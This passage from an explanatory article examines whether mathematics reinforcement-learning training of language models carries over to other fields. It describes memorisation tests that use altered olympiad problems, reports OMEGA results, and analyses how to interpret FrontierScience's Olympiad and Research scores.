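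Most other experiments fall between these results. In the *Falcon-H1R* tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone carried over better than reinforcement learning on programming alone. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that mathematics training preserved or slightly improved two small models' scores in logic and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left models with a more even mix of skills than imitation did, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

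The experiments suggest that mathematics training improves reasoning in some other areas but not all. The clearest gains were in programming and planning, which, like mathematics, involve many steps and have checkable results. The models were all small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and their training was much shorter than a large laboratory's. Larger models might transfer more of what they learn, because they have more knowledge to reason with, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

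### Problems that look familiar

A model can also do well on new olympiad problems by recognising old ones underneath. One way to find out is to alter a known problem so that the standard solution no longer works. The fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) from 1959 is always in lowest terms. Change the 3 to a 1, and the old multipliers give

3(14n + 1) − 2(21n + 4) = −5

so the top and bottom might share a factor of 5. They do when n = 1, because the fraction is then 25/15. A model that has memorized the famous proof may announce that the new fraction is also in lowest terms, while one that follows the argument will notice the −5 and look for a counterexample.

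The difference between a model's scores on the original and altered problems indicates how much of its success comes from memory. If it solves 90% of the originals and 85% of the altered versions, memory explains little. A drop to 40% would mean that memory explains a lot, provided that the changes haven't made the problems harder.

Of the tests Cheng and colleagues ran, OMEGA comes closest to this. It tries to go beyond familiar mathematics with harder versions of a problem, combinations of skills, or problems that need a new approach. Mathematics training raised Qwen's score on OMEGA from 11.4% to 17.7%, but left Gemma's almost unchanged at about 14%. Qwen reached 25.1% when the training also included 5,000 programming problems. Even a model that solved 87% or 88% of ordinary competition problems failed most of OMEGA's problems, so its skill didn't extend far even within mathematics. However,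 OMEGA's score averages three kinds of problem and doesn't compare each problem with a familiar original, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to memory.

Knowledge of related mathematics can help a model even when a problem is new. Organisers try to avoid problems that depend on knowledge obscure to students, but models may have that knowledge. Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, and Epoch AI doubted that any contestant would have made the connection. Several models did, though it didn't help them enough to solve the problem. On another exam, partly remembering an article could replace the insight that a problem was meant to test.

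### Olympiad and research questions in science

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with both contest-style and research-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology, but not mathematics. Forty-two former olympiad medallists or national coaches wrote the short-answer problems, and 45 scientists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote tasks based on the kind of research they do. The public version has 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research tasks.

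An Olympiad question might ask where a small mass can stay at rest relative to two bodies orbiting each other. A Research task might ask for a full analysis of how to make a new conducting polymer and what explains its behavior, which should take an expert at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks each Research answer against that task's 10-point marking scheme, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success.

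GPT-5.2, the best model overall, got 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76% on the Olympiad questions. The Olympiad and Research scores aren't on the same scale, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much ability a model loses when it moves from contests to research. A model that earned 6 points on every Research task would score 0%, even though it had earned more than half of the available points. The researchers also removed or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, so neither percentage shows how models do on typical questions.

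No people took either test, which makes the gap even harder to interpret. If physicists outside the relevant speciality also scored 25% on the Research tasks, the gap would reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the limits of the models. Wang and colleagues leave a human comparison to future work and suggest that it may need experts in each question's speciality.

Changes within each set are easier to interpret. When GPT-5.2 used more computation to think, its Olympiad score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% and its Research score from 18% to 25%. Longer reasoning, which did so much for olympiad mathematics, therefore helped with research-style questions in science as well. But the older GPT-5 matched GPT-5.2's 25% on the Research tasks and beat GPT-5.1, and o3 did slightly worse when it thought for longer. With only 60 tasks, the standard error of a score of 25% is about

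√(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

so small differences between models on this set mean little.

FrontierScience can't show whether the methods that won the 2025 gold contributed to GPT-5.2's skill in science. GPT-5.2 came out after the gold, but newer models also had more data, more computation and further training in science itself. A laboratory could find out by training two versions of a later model, one with the gold-winning methods and one without, and comparing them in fields that neither was trained in. OpenAI and Google are in the best position to do this, but neither appears to have published such a comparison.
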